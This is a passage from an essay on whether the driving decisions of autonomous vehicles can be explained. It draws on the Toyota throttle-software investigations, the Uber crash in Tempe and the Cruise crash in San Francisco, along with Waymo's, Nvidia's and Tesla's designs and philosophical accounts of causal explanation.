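- Shop sign: first unit −0.5, second unit −0.87

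Plotted on paper, the three pairs of numbers are arrows from the same point, 120 degrees apart. The next layer measures how strongly a feature is present by multiplying the two units by that feature's pair of numbers, adding the products and replacing a negative result with zero. With only a bicycle in view, the bicycle result is 1 and the other two are −0.5, which become zero. The same works for a kerb alone or a sign alone, so two units can represent three features without confusing them when only one is present.

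Errors arise when features appear together. A bicycle beside a wet kerb gives 0.5 for the first unit and 0.87 for the second, and the next layer recovers each feature at only half strength. If all three features are in view, the values cancel to zero and the network detects none of them, including the bicycle. When features rarely occur together, this arrangement lowers the average error, so training may well produce it.

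Researchers call this arrangement superposition and have found it in small networks they trained to study it. Its extent in a large driving model is harder to establish. Where it occurs, examining units one at a time won't reveal what the network represents, because a first unit at −0.5 could mean a kerb or a sign, and only the combination with the second unit distinguishes them. One line of research tries to separate the features with sparse autoencoders, additional networks trained for that purpose.

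### The program that runs the network

A neural network does need some written code to run it, and this code is short and clear. Leaving out details, it looks something like this:

```
for layer in layers:
    values = multiply(layer.weights, values)    # combine the inputs
    values = negatives_to_zero(values)          # switch off negative units
```

Every line of the program that runs the network has a purpose, and an engineer could check the whole program in minutes. The engineer would learn very little about when the car will brake, though, because the weights are in a separate file. Changing the 2 in h₂ to a 1, with no change to the program, makes h₁ − h₂ equal to 2v. The car then brakes for anything it is approaching, even a cyclist a kilometre away.

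A company's claim that engineers wrote and reviewed all the code in its driving system may be true but still leave out most of what determines the car's behaviour.

Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, compare trained networks with the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which holds that four colours are enough for any map if neighbouring regions must differ. In 1977 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken reduced the problem to 1,834 cases and had a computer check them, which took more than a month. No human could check all that work by hand. But Duede and Davey explain that Appel and Haken could in principle say at any moment which case the computer was working on and what it was doing with it, because it was following the method they would have used themselves. Someone who trained a neural network to judge the same cases might know which case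 it was processing but not how it was reaching its answer.

The example shows that a calculation can be far too long for anyone to follow and still consist of steps with known purposes. It is a favourable example, though, because the program applied the same method 1,834 times, and most software in cars doesn't repeat a single method in this way.

### Toyota's throttle software

From the 2002 model year, the Toyota Camry had no mechanical linkage between the accelerator pedal and the throttle valve, which controls the engine's air supply and therefore its power. Sensors measured the pedal's position, software calculated how far to open the throttle, and a motor moved it. After some owners reported that their cars had accelerated by themselves, the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, asked NASA whether the electronics could be responsible. NASA concentrated on the 2005 Camry and reported its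 findings in *National Highway Traffic Safety Administration Toyota Unintended Acceleration Investigation* (2011).

The same model's software was central to Bookout v. Toyota, a 2013 Oklahoma trial over a crash that killed a passenger, Barbara Schwarz. Slides by one of the plaintiffs' experts, Koopman (2014), summarise the dispute. Toyota argued that the driver, Jean Bookout, had pressed the wrong pedal. The plaintiffs blamed the throttle system, and took 150 feet of skid marks as a sign that she had been braking against an open throttle.

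Programmers wrote this code and documented it thoroughly. According to the software appendix to the NASA report, the main source files contained 256,647 lines, excluding comments and blank lines, and 241,683 comments in Japanese, nearly one for every line. Variable names followed a strict convention. For example, the prefix s2t_ meant a signed two-byte number used in only one part of the program.

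The code was hard to follow. NASA found one quantity that had 1,002 different names, and one name, sts_flags1, that referred to 57 different objects. NOT_EXIST meant 0 in some files and 255 in others. The longest function had 740 lines, although a common limit is 60 to 75. In one place the program set a variable to −1 and on the next line tested whether it was 0, so the lines that depended on the test could not run unless something corrupted the memory. Someone who read only those lines could explain what they were for, but would be describing something the car never normally did.

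Much of the data was in global variables, which any part of the program can change. NASA gives two totals, 9,273 externally visible variables and 11,528 shared variables that aren't constants, and Barr uses the larger one. The software consisted of 24 tasks, small programs that take turns on the processor, and an urgent task can interrupt another one halfway through. Suppose one task reads a value of 20 to add 1 to it. Before it can finish, a more urgent task changes the value to 50. The first task then resumes and writes 21, so the 50 is lost even though every line in both tasks is correct.

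To rule out this kind of fault, an engineer has to look at every task that uses the variable, and in the Camry some variables were shared by as many as 14 tasks. Toyota told NASA that its engineers had checked all of them by hand. NASA estimated that a thorough check would take 17 to 34 weeks.

Barr, who testified for the plaintiffs, also measured cyclomatic complexity, which for a simple function is the number of yes-or-no branches plus one. The two-second rule scores 2. In the Camry's software, 67 functions scored over 50, which Barr labels "untestable", and the one that calculated the throttle angle scored over 100. A function with a hundred branches in a row can have up to 2¹⁰⁰ routes through it, as many as the possible on-off patterns in a neural network with a hundred units. But the branches in the code test named quantities, so someone with a record of one route can usually read what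 happened along it.

In 2007, one of Toyota's own programmers described the engine software as "spaghetti-like", according to the consultancy Safety Research & Strategies (2013). An automatic checker gave a more favorable result of 1.41 warnings per thousand lines, or 0.74 counting comments and blank lines. NASA considers a figure near or below one a sign of a well-managed process.

One widely repeated criticism is that the code violates MISRA, a set of coding rules from the motor industry. The number of violations depends heavily on how many rules one checks. NASA's reports on 35 of the rules add up to 7,134 violations, nearly all of them of three rules about macros and similar text substitutions. Barr checked the full set and found more than 80,000.

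#### Two conclusions about the same code

NASA's engineers used software to help them read the code. Some programs searched it for suspicious patterns. Another, a model checker, worked through every possible sequence of events in simplified models of the parts that read the pedal and drove the throttle motor. The engineers examined more than 280,000 lines for a way the main processor could open the throttle without leaving a fault code, and found none.

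NASA concluded that the electronics were unlikely to have caused the large throttle openings that owners had described. The report adds that the system was too complex for anyone to prove it safe, and that the lack of proof against it "does not vindicate the system". The U.S. Department of Transportation announced the result with a simpler statement from a NASA engineer, who said NASA had found no evidence that an electronic malfunction had caused large unintended accelerations.

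Barr reached a very different conclusion after about 18 months with the code, on a team that included three other engineers from his firm. In his account, a task he calls Task X uses the pedal's position to work out how far to open the throttle. A single wrong bit in the operating system's memory can stop this task. The separate task that drives the motor keeps running and holds the throttle at the last setting it received, so the pedal no longer has any effect. The five fail-safe modes don't help because they are also part of Task X. A watchdog timer was meant to restart the computer if the software stopped working properly, but it couldn't detect the loss of most tasks.

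Engineers tested this in a car by setting the cruise control to 68 mph and then stopping the task. The car accelerated past 90 mph, and no fail-safe acted for about 30 seconds. If the driver was already braking when the task stopped, the backup acted only after the driver fully released the brake, which few people would do in a runaway car. In a statement in the Center for Auto Safety's *An Update on Toyota and Unintended Acceleration* (2013), Barr says that his team found the malfunction NASA had looked for.

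The disagreement is partly about facts. NASA wrote that the software protected the throttle variables by storing multiple copies. Barr says the most important of these variables, the target throttle angle, had no second copy. He also says Toyota told NASA that the main processor's memory had error correction, when it didn't, and that a critical area of working memory was at most 41 per cent full, when his own figure was 94 per cent. Barr's team received the source code for the second chip, which monitored the main processor, but NASA never did. Barr was an expert for one side, so his account of what Toyota told NASA deserves some caution. But his claim about stored copies contradicts a specific sentence in NASA's report, and other engineers with access to the code could settle the question by checking it.

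NASA wanted to know whether a fault in the electronics could realistically explain hundreds of complaints, while Barr had to say whether the software had more likely than not caused one crash.

Philip Koopman, the plaintiffs' other software expert, relied much less on individual lines of code. He testified in the District Court of Oklahoma County's *Transcript of Afternoon Trial Proceedings* (2013) that a safety-critical system is unsafe if it has a single point of failure, a fault that can cause disaster by itself. The remedy is two independent computers, each with its own inputs, that compare results and shut down or restart if the results differ. Toyota's two chips shared a converter for their input signals. The fail-safes also ran on the same processors as the calculations they were supposed to check, and Koopman saw no reason to trust a processor to check its own calculations after it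 had already produced an error.

NASA's investigators had studied the same design and saw several layers of defence, balanced against the risk of leaving drivers stranded. An argument like Koopman's doesn't require anyone to understand how the throttle angle was calculated, and it would apply in much the same way to a car with a neural network in place of Task X.

*Toyota's killer firmware* (Dunn, 2013) reports that the court ruled against Toyota on 24 October 2013. The cause of the crash is still uncertain. Barr concedes in his slides that he could not identify the specific defects with complete certainty. In *More on Bookout-Schwarz/Toyota*, a discussion on a system-safety mailing list, one contributor wrote that the trial had revealed plausible ways for the software to cause unintended acceleration but nothing that linked them directly to this crash. Another thought that was about right,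 depending on what counts as a direct link.

The investigators had to work with tangled code, and they also lacked what Creel calls run transparency. Barr says that restarting the car removed the evidence of a software failure, and NASA notes that the event recorder didn't register processor restarts.

Still, the code let Barr's team explain in a few sentences why the throttle would stay open and name the part responsible. They could also predict what would happen if that part stopped, and the test car behaved as predicted. They could do this even though nobody could follow the program as a whole, because its parts had jobs that people could identify.

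### A trained model that people can read

Some trained models are easier to understand than Toyota's code. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions that ends in an answer. To train one, a program tries many questions of the form "is this number below that value?" on a set of examples, and keeps the question that best separates the "brake" examples from the rest. It then repeats the search within each of the two groups. Suppose it does this with recordings of city driving, in which the closing speed never exceeds 10 m/s, and produces the following tree:

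1. Is the gap under 20 m? If not, don't brake. If so, go to question 2.
2. Is the closing speed over 7 m/s? If so, brake. If not, go to question 3.
3. Is the gap under 7 m? If so, brake. If not, don't.

At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the tree brakes at a gap of 18 m but not at 25 m, just like the written rule and the small network. But at a gap of 10 m and a closing speed of 6 m/s, the time to contact is about 1.7 seconds, so the written rule brakes, while the tree doesn't. The rule's boundary between braking and not braking is a sloping line, which a tree with questions like these can only approximate with steps.

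The training program, not an engineer, chose the 20 m because it separated the examples well, as with the 3 in h₁. Yet anyone can see what question 1 does and that it is dangerous. On a faster road, with a closing speed of 20 m/s and a gap of 30 m, the car has 1.5 seconds before impact and the tree doesn't brake. A reader might even guess the reason, that the recordings contained no fast approaches. A similar flaw in a large network would be difficult to find by reading its weights.

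A decision tree isn't necessarily legible. One with 50,000 questions is as hard to understand as any other long program. People also combine hundreds of trees and average their answers, which often gives better predictions, but then no single tree accounts for the result. In a tree that works directly on a camera image, the first question might be whether pixel 14,207 is brighter than 0.6. A reader can understand that question without being able to tell what it has to do with cyclists.

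### A difference of degree

A programmer put the division in the two-second rule for a reason, but nobody chose the 3 in the network, which came from training. This difference in origin alone does not determine whether a component is a black box. The decision tree was trained and is not a black box, while the Toyota software is one even though people wrote it.

A decision is easier to understand when a person can put more of the path from input to action into words that answer her question, and can do so with less work. It helps if the inputs are named quantities, such as the gap, instead of pixels, if each step does one job, if only a few steps affect each other, and if there is a reliable record of what each step is for. Written code usually has more of these advantages, because engineers need them in order to write it at all. But code can gradually lose them through duplicate names, shared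 variables and long functions, and a trained model can be designed to have some of them. These advantages are all matters of degree, so the difference between a readable system and a black box is also one of degree.

By this measure, the small network is clearer than Toyota's throttle software, since one line of algebra explains it completely. A large driving network is much less readable than either. For someone with a week to investigate a crash, this difference in degree is probably large enough to count as a difference in kind. That is less obvious for a team with 18 months and good tools.

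Engineers write each step of code for a purpose, so they can compare what it does with what it was meant to do and call any mismatch a bug. Some safety standards build on this by requiring developers to trace each piece of software back to the requirement it serves. Engineers can also detect that a trained network brakes too late and retrain it until it brakes earlier, but they can't point to the weight that was wrong, because no weight has an intended value to compare it with.

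## Systems that combine written rules with trained parts

When a car combines written code with trained components, an explanation of what it did has to cover both. Two crashes show how much such an explanation can reveal. In each case, the car recorded the data its modules passed to one another, and investigators published at least part of the record.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90 with Uber's own sensors and software, was driving itself at about 45 mph. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, obtained the car's data from Uber and had the company play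 back the sensor recordings. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes the software and lists what it did in the last ten seconds before the crash.

The perception software combined lidar, radar and camera data and labelled each object as a vehicle, a bicycle, a pedestrian or "other". The prediction software then assigned each object a goal based on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, for example, usually had the goal of following that lane. The software used the goal and the object's earlier positions, known as its tracking history, to predict where the object might go next.

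Some of the rules in this software had a large effect that night:

- When an object's label changed, the software stopped using its tracking history.
- An object labelled "other" had no goal. The software assumed that it would stay where it was, and disregarded it unless it was directly in the car's path.
- A pedestrian away from a crosswalk had no explicit goal either. The software could still project her path from her speed, but only while it kept labelling her a pedestrian.
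- If avoiding a collision would take braking harder than 7 m/s², or braking that built up faster than 5 m/s³, the software held back its planned braking for one second.

Uber called the last rule action suppression, and told the NTSB that it was needed because false alarms could make the car brake violently and unnecessarily. During that second, the software checked the hazard again and looked for a way around it, or the operator took control. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the crash, adds that the operator received no alert when the second began. If the car still could not avoid the collision within its braking limits, the software sounded an alarm and slowed the car gradually, rather than braking hard to make the impact less severe.

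The table below sorts the timeline into outputs that the car logged without a reason and the effects of rules that engineers had written.

| Seconds before impact | Logged output, with no reason given | Effect of the written rules |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects an object: "vehicle" | No path predicted, and the object is not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Lidar detects an object: "other" | No history and no goal, so assumed static |
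| 4.2 | "Vehicle" | New label, so no history; assumed static |
| 3.9 | Still "vehicle" | History available again; expected to continue along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates several times between "vehicle" and "other" | History lost at each change; prediction alternates between static and left lane |
| 2.6 | "Bicycle" | New label, so no history; assumed static |
| 2.5 | Still "bicycle" | Expected to continue along the left lane |
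| 1.5 | "Other" | Assumed static, partly in the car's lane; the planner prepares to pass on the right |
| 1.2 | "Bicycle" | Expected to travel along the car's own lane; no room left to steer round it; action suppression begins |
| 0.2 | Still "bicycle" | Suppression ends, the alarm sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |

The operator took hold of the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the impact, at 39 mph, and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

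An engineer can explain every entry in the right-hand column. At 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that Herzberg would stay in the left lane because it had labelled her a bicycle, and it assigned bicycles the goal of following their lane. The plan at 1.5 seconds to pass her on the right was reasonable for a stationary object, and the software was treating her as one because it had just lost her tracking history. But she was walking from left to right, so the plan would have taken the car towards where she was heading.

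The log also shows that the car was slowing for a right turn at the next intersection, under a plan it had made 3.6 seconds before impact. Its speed fell from 44.6 to 43.8 mph between 2.5 and 1.5 seconds before impact, and someone who saw only the speeds might think the car had begun to react to her.

It is possible to know what a rule says without knowing its purpose. Uber explained why it had added action suppression, but the NTSB gives no reason for discarding the tracking history. One possible reason is that a change of label can mean the software has confused two objects, so the old positions may belong to a different object. Somebody at Uber could presumably have given the actual reason.

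#### The unexplained labels

No such account exists for the labels in the middle column. The log records that the label changed from "vehicle" to "other" and later to "bicycle", but not which features of the sensor data led to each label. The NTSB doesn't say how the classifier worked, or even that it was trained, though software that labels objects in lidar and camera data nearly always is. A plausible explanation is that the training data contained few people pushing bicycles across a road at night, but nothing in the log confirms this.

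The classifier might not have caused all the label changes. Uber's software also combined the sensors' data using a scheme that gave some tracking methods priority over others and favoured recent observations. A label could have changed because the classifier produced a new answer or because the scheme began to favour a different source. The published timeline lists the sensor behind each label, but that isn't enough to tell which of the two caused a change.

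The Vehicle Automation Report seems to explain the misclassification in one sentence, which says that the software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian because she was crossing away from a crosswalk, and that the design made no provision for jaywalkers. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* goes further and states that the software could not label anyone a pedestrian except near a crosswalk. That claim is hard to reconcile with the NTSB's description of the prediction rules, which covers people labeled "pedestrian" who are away from a crosswalk. The missing provision explains why the software had no goal to assign to someone crossing in the middle of the block, but not why it classified Herzberg as a vehicle.

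The logs of what passed between the modules were enough to locate the failure. The perception module kept changing its label for the object, and each time the prediction module lost the information it needed. The labels probably came from a trained component, and why it produced them remained unknown.

Uber fixed the fault without them by changing the prediction software after the crash to keep an object's earlier positions even when its label changes. A series of positions running from the left-turn lanes towards the right-hand lane would have shown that something was crossing the road, whether the software classified it as a vehicle, a bicycle or a pedestrian.

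#### Calculating the effect of the rules

Because the braking rules are written down, anyone can estimate what different rules would have done. The formula s²/2g, used above for the two-second rule, gives the braking that the car needed at each moment. At the first detection the car was roughly 108 m from the point of impact, and could have stopped with gentle braking of about 1.8 m/s². When the label first changed to "bicycle", the figure was about 4 m/s². At 1.2 seconds, with 22 m left, it was about 8.4 m/s². (These figures are approximate, since they rely on the speeds and times in the log.)

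That last figure is above the software's limit of 7 m/s², which is why the emergency rule applied. It is slightly below the roughly 9 m/s² that the police thought the car could manage on that road, but brakes take a moment to reach full force, so by then the car would almost certainly have hit her anyway.

Braking at once could still have reduced the impact speed, but the limit on how quickly braking could build up would have prevented most of the possible reduction. At 5 m/s³, the car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2. Even without the suppression rule, it would have hit her at about 35 mph instead of 39. Uber later removed action suppression and raised the build-up limit to 20 m/s³. With those settings, and assuming the brakes respond instantly, the car would have hit her at about 23 mph.

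The suppression rule was thus less important on its own than it first appears. It did damage in combination with the slow build-up of braking and, above all, the four seconds the software had already lost. Uber told the NTSB that false alarms had not increased since it removed the rule, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph.

No similar calculation is possible for the classifier. To find out how it would have labelled Herzberg without the bicycle, an engineer would have to alter the sensor data and run the software again. Uber did run the original data through a newer version of its software, from September 2018. The company reported that this version correctly labelled her as a pedestrian at about 88 m, 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, and that it would have begun to brake more than 4 seconds before. But the newer version included other changes besides the new prediction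 and braking rules, so the test doesn't show which changes made the difference. It also doesn't explain why the old software labelled her incorrectly.

### The probable cause in Tempe

The software's rules and labels explain why the car didn't brake. The NTSB had to answer the broader question of why the crash happened. It found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her mobile phone distracted her throughout the trip.

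Investigators measured the operator's distraction using video from a camera facing her. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 per cent of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Her last look down began 6 seconds before the impact and lasted about 5 seconds, covering nearly the whole period in which the software was changing its labels. The NTSB found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a police re-enactment described by IEEE Spectrum, a driver in the same car could see an officer with a bicycle from at least 194 m away.

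The NTSB also listed contributing factors, most of which concerned Uber. The company had inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks, did not supervise its operators effectively, and lacked adequate measures against automation complacency, the tendency of people to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. The NTSB attributed these failures to an inadequate safety culture. The other factors were that Herzberg crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona's transport department provided too little oversight of automated vehicle testing.

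Some of Uber's decisions removed protection from the car. According to IEEE Spectrum, Uber cut the number of operators in each car from two to one in October 2017. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking that could detect pedestrians and cyclists, but Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself. The two companies said that Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies, and that the brakes had no way to prioritize one system's commands over the other's. After the crash, Uber moved its radars to another frequency and worked out with Volvo which system should have priority.

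The suppression rule made sense only if an alert person was ready to brake during that second, but Uber had one operator per car, weak supervision and no alert to tell her that the second had started. An investigator who studied only the code would have found the rule working as intended.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman who was crossing a San Francisco street against the signal, and threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her and stopped, then started moving again and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes, and released the analysis with many passages blacked out (Cruise, 2024). Philip Koopman, who had testified against Toyota in the Bookout trial, combined the timelines in Exponent's analysis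 into one. His *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) is considerably more critical of the vehicle than Exponent is.

Unlike the car in Tempe, the robotaxi correctly labelled the woman as a pedestrian and tracked her for more than half a minute. A trained model predicted the paths of the people and vehicles around it. While the woman was crossing the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph because the model predicted that she would be out of the way before it arrived. The prediction was correct, but Koopman points out that California requires drivers to slow down or otherwise take care when they approach someone in a crosswalk, and that the car may have broken this rule. Even when a trained model's predictions are accurate, how much risk the planner should take in relying on them is a separate question.

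The woman then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. By this time the robotaxi's predicted paths for her and the Nissan were consistent with a collision. The planner compared each path with the robotaxi's own, but it didn't consider that the woman and the Nissan might collide with each other. People can state this limitation in a sentence, and investigators could establish it because they had the predicted paths.

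After the Nissan hit the woman, the robotaxi's software recognised her only intermittently. It sent a braking command 0.25 seconds before the robotaxi hit her, because it detected something in the space ahead but had not identified it as a person. The robotaxi had slowed only from 19.1 to 18.6 mph at impact.

Exponent calculated that braking would have prevented contact if the software had requested it at least 0.78 seconds before impact. Koopman uses this figure to argue that the car could physically have stopped in time. However, the pedestrian had only just landed in the robotaxi's lane at that moment, so the software would have needed to react instantly. Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman's argument is more convincing about the preceding seconds, when the robotaxi had a full view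 of the pedestrian stranded in the next lane, and then of a collision. It could have slowed down as a precaution well before she fell in front of it.

#### Why the robotaxi moved again

The investigators could explain the second movement almost completely. The collision software classified the crash as a side impact, although the woman had been in front of the car. The software calculated the location of an impact from the objects the car had been tracking just beforehand, and the lidar sensors it relied on detected only her raised leg, which was bent outwards towards the next lane.

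The severity of the response depended on where the impact was. A frontal collision with a pedestrian would have led to an emergency stop, but for this side impact the rules required the car to pull over in the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but the map had the wrong label for the lane's edge, so the software didn't classify the position as a proper stopping place. The car began to move again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and reached 7.7 mph. It stopped only because one rear wheel was turning differently from the others, which the software treated as a malfunction.

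Much of this explanation concerns the written part of the system and the map, but it also covers the mistaken location, which came from the tracking software. Exponent could explain that error by examining what the sensors could detect, without interpreting any weights. Investigators can't always find an outside cause like this. For example, the published analysis reports that the software repeatedly lost and regained the label "pedestrian" after the Nissan's impact, but doesn't explain what happened inside the classifier each time.

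According to Exponent, losing the label didn't contribute to the dragging. When Cruise's software chose its response to a collision, it treated everything except motor vehicles and similarly large objects as a vulnerable person, including objects it couldn't identify. Uber's software predicted that an unidentified object would stay still. Nobody published the reasons the labels were unreliable in either car, but the written rule for unknown objects made that unreliability harmless in Cruise's case and dangerous in Uber's. Engineers can choose a cautious default without understanding why a classifier sometimes fails.

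As in Tempe, investigators found no broken sensor and no ordinary software fault. Koopman therefore regards the crash as a functional insufficiency, in which every part works as designed but the design is inadequate for the situation.

Cruise's handling of the crash also shows that a company may have an explanation that does not reach the people who need it. By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew about the dragging, but the staff who briefed regulators that day did not mention it. They relied on a video, which some officials may not have seen in full because of connection problems. On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's permit to operate driverless cars. Exponent's engineers examined the perception, prediction and planning data frame by frame. The public version of their analysis omits much of this material, so some of the remaining opacity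 is due to secrecy.

### Waymo, Nvidia and Tesla in 2026

Developers now give trained networks a larger share of the driving than Uber did in 2018. Outsiders learn about the latest designs mainly from the companies, which have an interest in making them sound safe, so the descriptions below are claims rather than findings.

#### Waymo

Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a Driver that operates the car, a Simulator for training and testing it, and a Critic that evaluates its driving. All three are based on one large trained model. Jones (2025), in *Waymo opens up about safety tech as autonomous cars face scrutiny*, presents Waymo's post as an attempt to build trust after several deadly incidents involving pets.

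The large model has two main components, according to *AI driver learns in simulated environments*, a copy of Waymo's text on an investors' forum. The first combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. It produces a list of objects, information about what they are, and embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that other parts of the network use. The second is a vision-language model, a network trained on images and text, which interprets complicated scenes. In August Waymo (2026) described the combination as "thinking fast and slow".

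The blogger bengravell, in *Waymo AI*, summarises the company's post as saying that the Driver's output then passes through a separate safety validator on board the car, and adds that this validator is "presumably not learned". If bengravell's guess is right and the validator consists of written rules, an investigator could find the rule that allowed or rejected a trajectory, but if it is another trained network, she would have a second set of unexplained outputs.

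With the company's cooperation, she could probably inspect the list of objects, the proposed trajectory and the validator's decision. She could then tell whether the car had detected a cyclist and whether the validator had rejected the plan. But the plan might depend on more than the object list, as with the research model UniAD, because the embeddings carry information too. Also, according to bengravell, the networks in the cars are smaller ones that Waymo trained to imitate the large model, so an explanation that is correct for the large model might not hold for the smaller one in the car.

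Simulation may help investigators answer questions that they can't answer from the log. In February Waymo (2026) introduced a simulator that can start from a real event and continue with artificial camera and lidar data. An investigator could use such a simulator to move the cyclist half a metre to the left and see whether the car still brakes. But a trained network produces the artificial data, so she would need to make sure that any change in the car's behaviour came from the cyclist's position and not from a flaw in the data.

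Srikanth Thirumalai, Waymo's vice president of onboard software, told Axios that competitors introduce risks by relying on single end-to-end systems, because even the best AI models "hallucinate". Waymo's own cars also depend on large trained models. It is reasonable to expect an independent check to catch some of a model's mistakes, but tests are needed to show how many.

#### Nvidia

In Nvidia's design, an end-to-end model drives the car and a conventional safety system runs alongside it. An investigator would first want to know which system was in control at each moment and what caused control to switch. If the conventional system was in control, she could examine its objects and rules much as the NTSB did in Tempe. A backup system, rather than the main planner, once stopped a Motional car for a cyclist, so an explanation of that stop has to begin with the backup.

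If the end-to-end model was in control, the conventional system's records would be less useful. They might show that a cyclist was 20 m ahead and that the safety system had accepted the planned trajectory, but not whether the end-to-end model had responded to the cyclist, because that model processes the sensor data separately. Nvidia's model can also generate written reasons for its manoeuvres, but these are another output of the network, and an investigator would have to check them against its behaviour.

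#### Tesla

With Tesla's single end-to-end system, an investigator could examine the camera images, the driving commands, and any other outputs, such as detected objects, that Tesla had trained the network to produce and chosen to save. If Tesla gave her access to the network, she could also rerun it with altered images.

A network of this kind driving in Tempe would have had no written rule for discarding an object's history, so it might have avoided the fault that delayed Uber's car. If it had failed for another reason, though, the investigators would have had a video of Herzberg crossing the road, a record of a car that didn't brake, and perhaps very little to show how one led to the other. They could have drawn up a table like the one above only if the company had built in intermediate outputs and recorded them.

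The NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations* notes that there is no requirement to record data about how automated driving systems operate, whether they assist a driver or replace one. In its reports on two fatal Tesla crashes, in Williston, Florida, and Mountain View, California, the agency recommended that federal authorities decide which data investigators need and require manufacturers to record them. Without such a requirement, each manufacturer decides which steps between the sensors and the brakes investigators can see.

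## What counts as an explanation of one driving decision

Even with a complete record of a car's sensors, software and brakes, investigators must still decide what would count as an explanation of one decision. The right answer to "Why did the car brake?" depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind. A passenger may want to know why the car braked instead of carrying on, while a driver who nearly hit it from behind may want to know why it braked hard instead of gently.

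### Braking rather than what?

Philosophers call the event that happened the "fact" and the alternative the "foil". In an example from *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, Elizabeth opens a door because she is hot. That is a good explanation if the foil is leaving the door closed, but not if the foil is turning on the air conditioning, because being hot would have been a reason to do that too.

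Suppose the car catching up with the cyclist brakes gently and stays in its lane. Each foil needs a different answer:

- Why did it brake and not continue? The cyclist was less than two seconds ahead.
- Why did it brake and not swerve to the left? A van was coming the other way.
- Why did it brake gently and not hard? The gap was still long enough for gentle braking.

The cyclist's presence doesn't explain why the car braked instead of swerving, since she was a reason to do either. The foil also has to be more specific than "not braking", which includes continuing, speeding up and swerving, because an explanation may fit one of these but not the others. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) points out that the foil is usually only one of the ways in which the fact could have failed to happen.

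A contrastive question, which asks why one thing happened instead of another, is often easier to answer than a request for all the causes of an event. According to *Explainable AI* (2017), a person only needs to understand the difference between the two cases, and may not even know the other causes. An investigator who asks why the car braked instead of swerving can ignore how the network recognised the cyclist, because that applies equally to both manoeuvres. However, people often don't state the alternative they have in mind, so software that generates explanations has to guess it or ask.

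*Contrastive Explanation* (2018) distinguishes these "rather than" questions from "but" questions, which compare two events that both happened, such as "Why did the car brake for this cyclist but not for the one a minute earlier?" The answer has to name a difference between the two cases, perhaps that the earlier cyclist was in a separate lane. Explaining each case separately, however completely, would not properly answer the question.

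In a rule-based planner such as PDM-Closed, the foil (the alternative the car did not take) is often one of the fifteen candidate trajectories. An engineer can compare its score with that of the chosen trajectory and see whether it scored worse on traffic rules, progress or comfort. A purely end-to-end model has no such candidates, so she has to change the scene until the car does something else.

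### Single events and general tendencies

The claim that wet roads cause crashes is about how often crashes happen, and it can be true even if the wet road did not cause a particular crash. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, calls the general relationship type causality and the relationship in a single event actual causality. His example of actual causality is a claim that faulty brakes, and not the pouring rain or the driver's drunkenness, caused an accident.

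Suppose a fleet's cars stop for no visible reason once every 10,000 miles in daylight and five times every 10,000 miles at dusk. This is good evidence that dusk makes such stops more frequent. But if the causes of the daytime stops are just as common at dusk, about one in five of the dusk stops has nothing to do with the light. An investigator can't tell from these rates whether a particular dusk stop was one of those.

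A factor can cause a particular event while making such events rarer overall. A reflective sign before a sharp bend may prevent many sudden stops by getting cars to slow down early, but one evening a network might mistake the sign for a pedestrian and brake suddenly.

Explaining a single event requires general knowledge. An investigator can't work out whether lightning started a particular fire without knowing what lightning does to dry wood. Similarly, explaining a decision by a car with a trained driving model requires knowing how the car would respond to a slightly different scene. Investigators usually find this out by running the model again on that scene.

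### The but-for test

Under the standard legal test for the cause of a single event, A caused B if both happened and B would not have happened but for A. By this test, the cyclist caused the car to slow down if it would have kept its speed on the same road without her. The test depends on a counterfactual, a statement of what would have happened if something had been different.

The but-for test fails when one cause produces an outcome that a backup cause would otherwise have produced. Philosophers call this preemption. In the standard example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle with perfect aim, and Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. If she hadn't thrown, Billy's rock would have shattered it a moment later, so her throw fails the test. Billy's throw also fails, since the bottle would have broken without it, so neither throw counts as a cause under the test.

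The counterfactual test also fails when two causes operate together and either would have been enough, which is called overdetermination. Suppose two arsonists drop matches in a dry forest, and each match could have burned it down alone. Neither match passes the test, because the forest would have burned without it.

Cars often have a backup that would have produced the same outcome, or two reasons for an action that would each have been enough, partly because engineers deliberately add backups. If the planner brakes for a cyclist and the emergency system would have braked half a second later, the but-for test implies that the planner's command didn't stop the car. If a car stops at a red light while a pedestrian is crossing in front of it, the test implies that neither the light nor the pedestrian caused the stop, because the car would have stopped for either one alone.

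### Halpern and Pearl's actual causes

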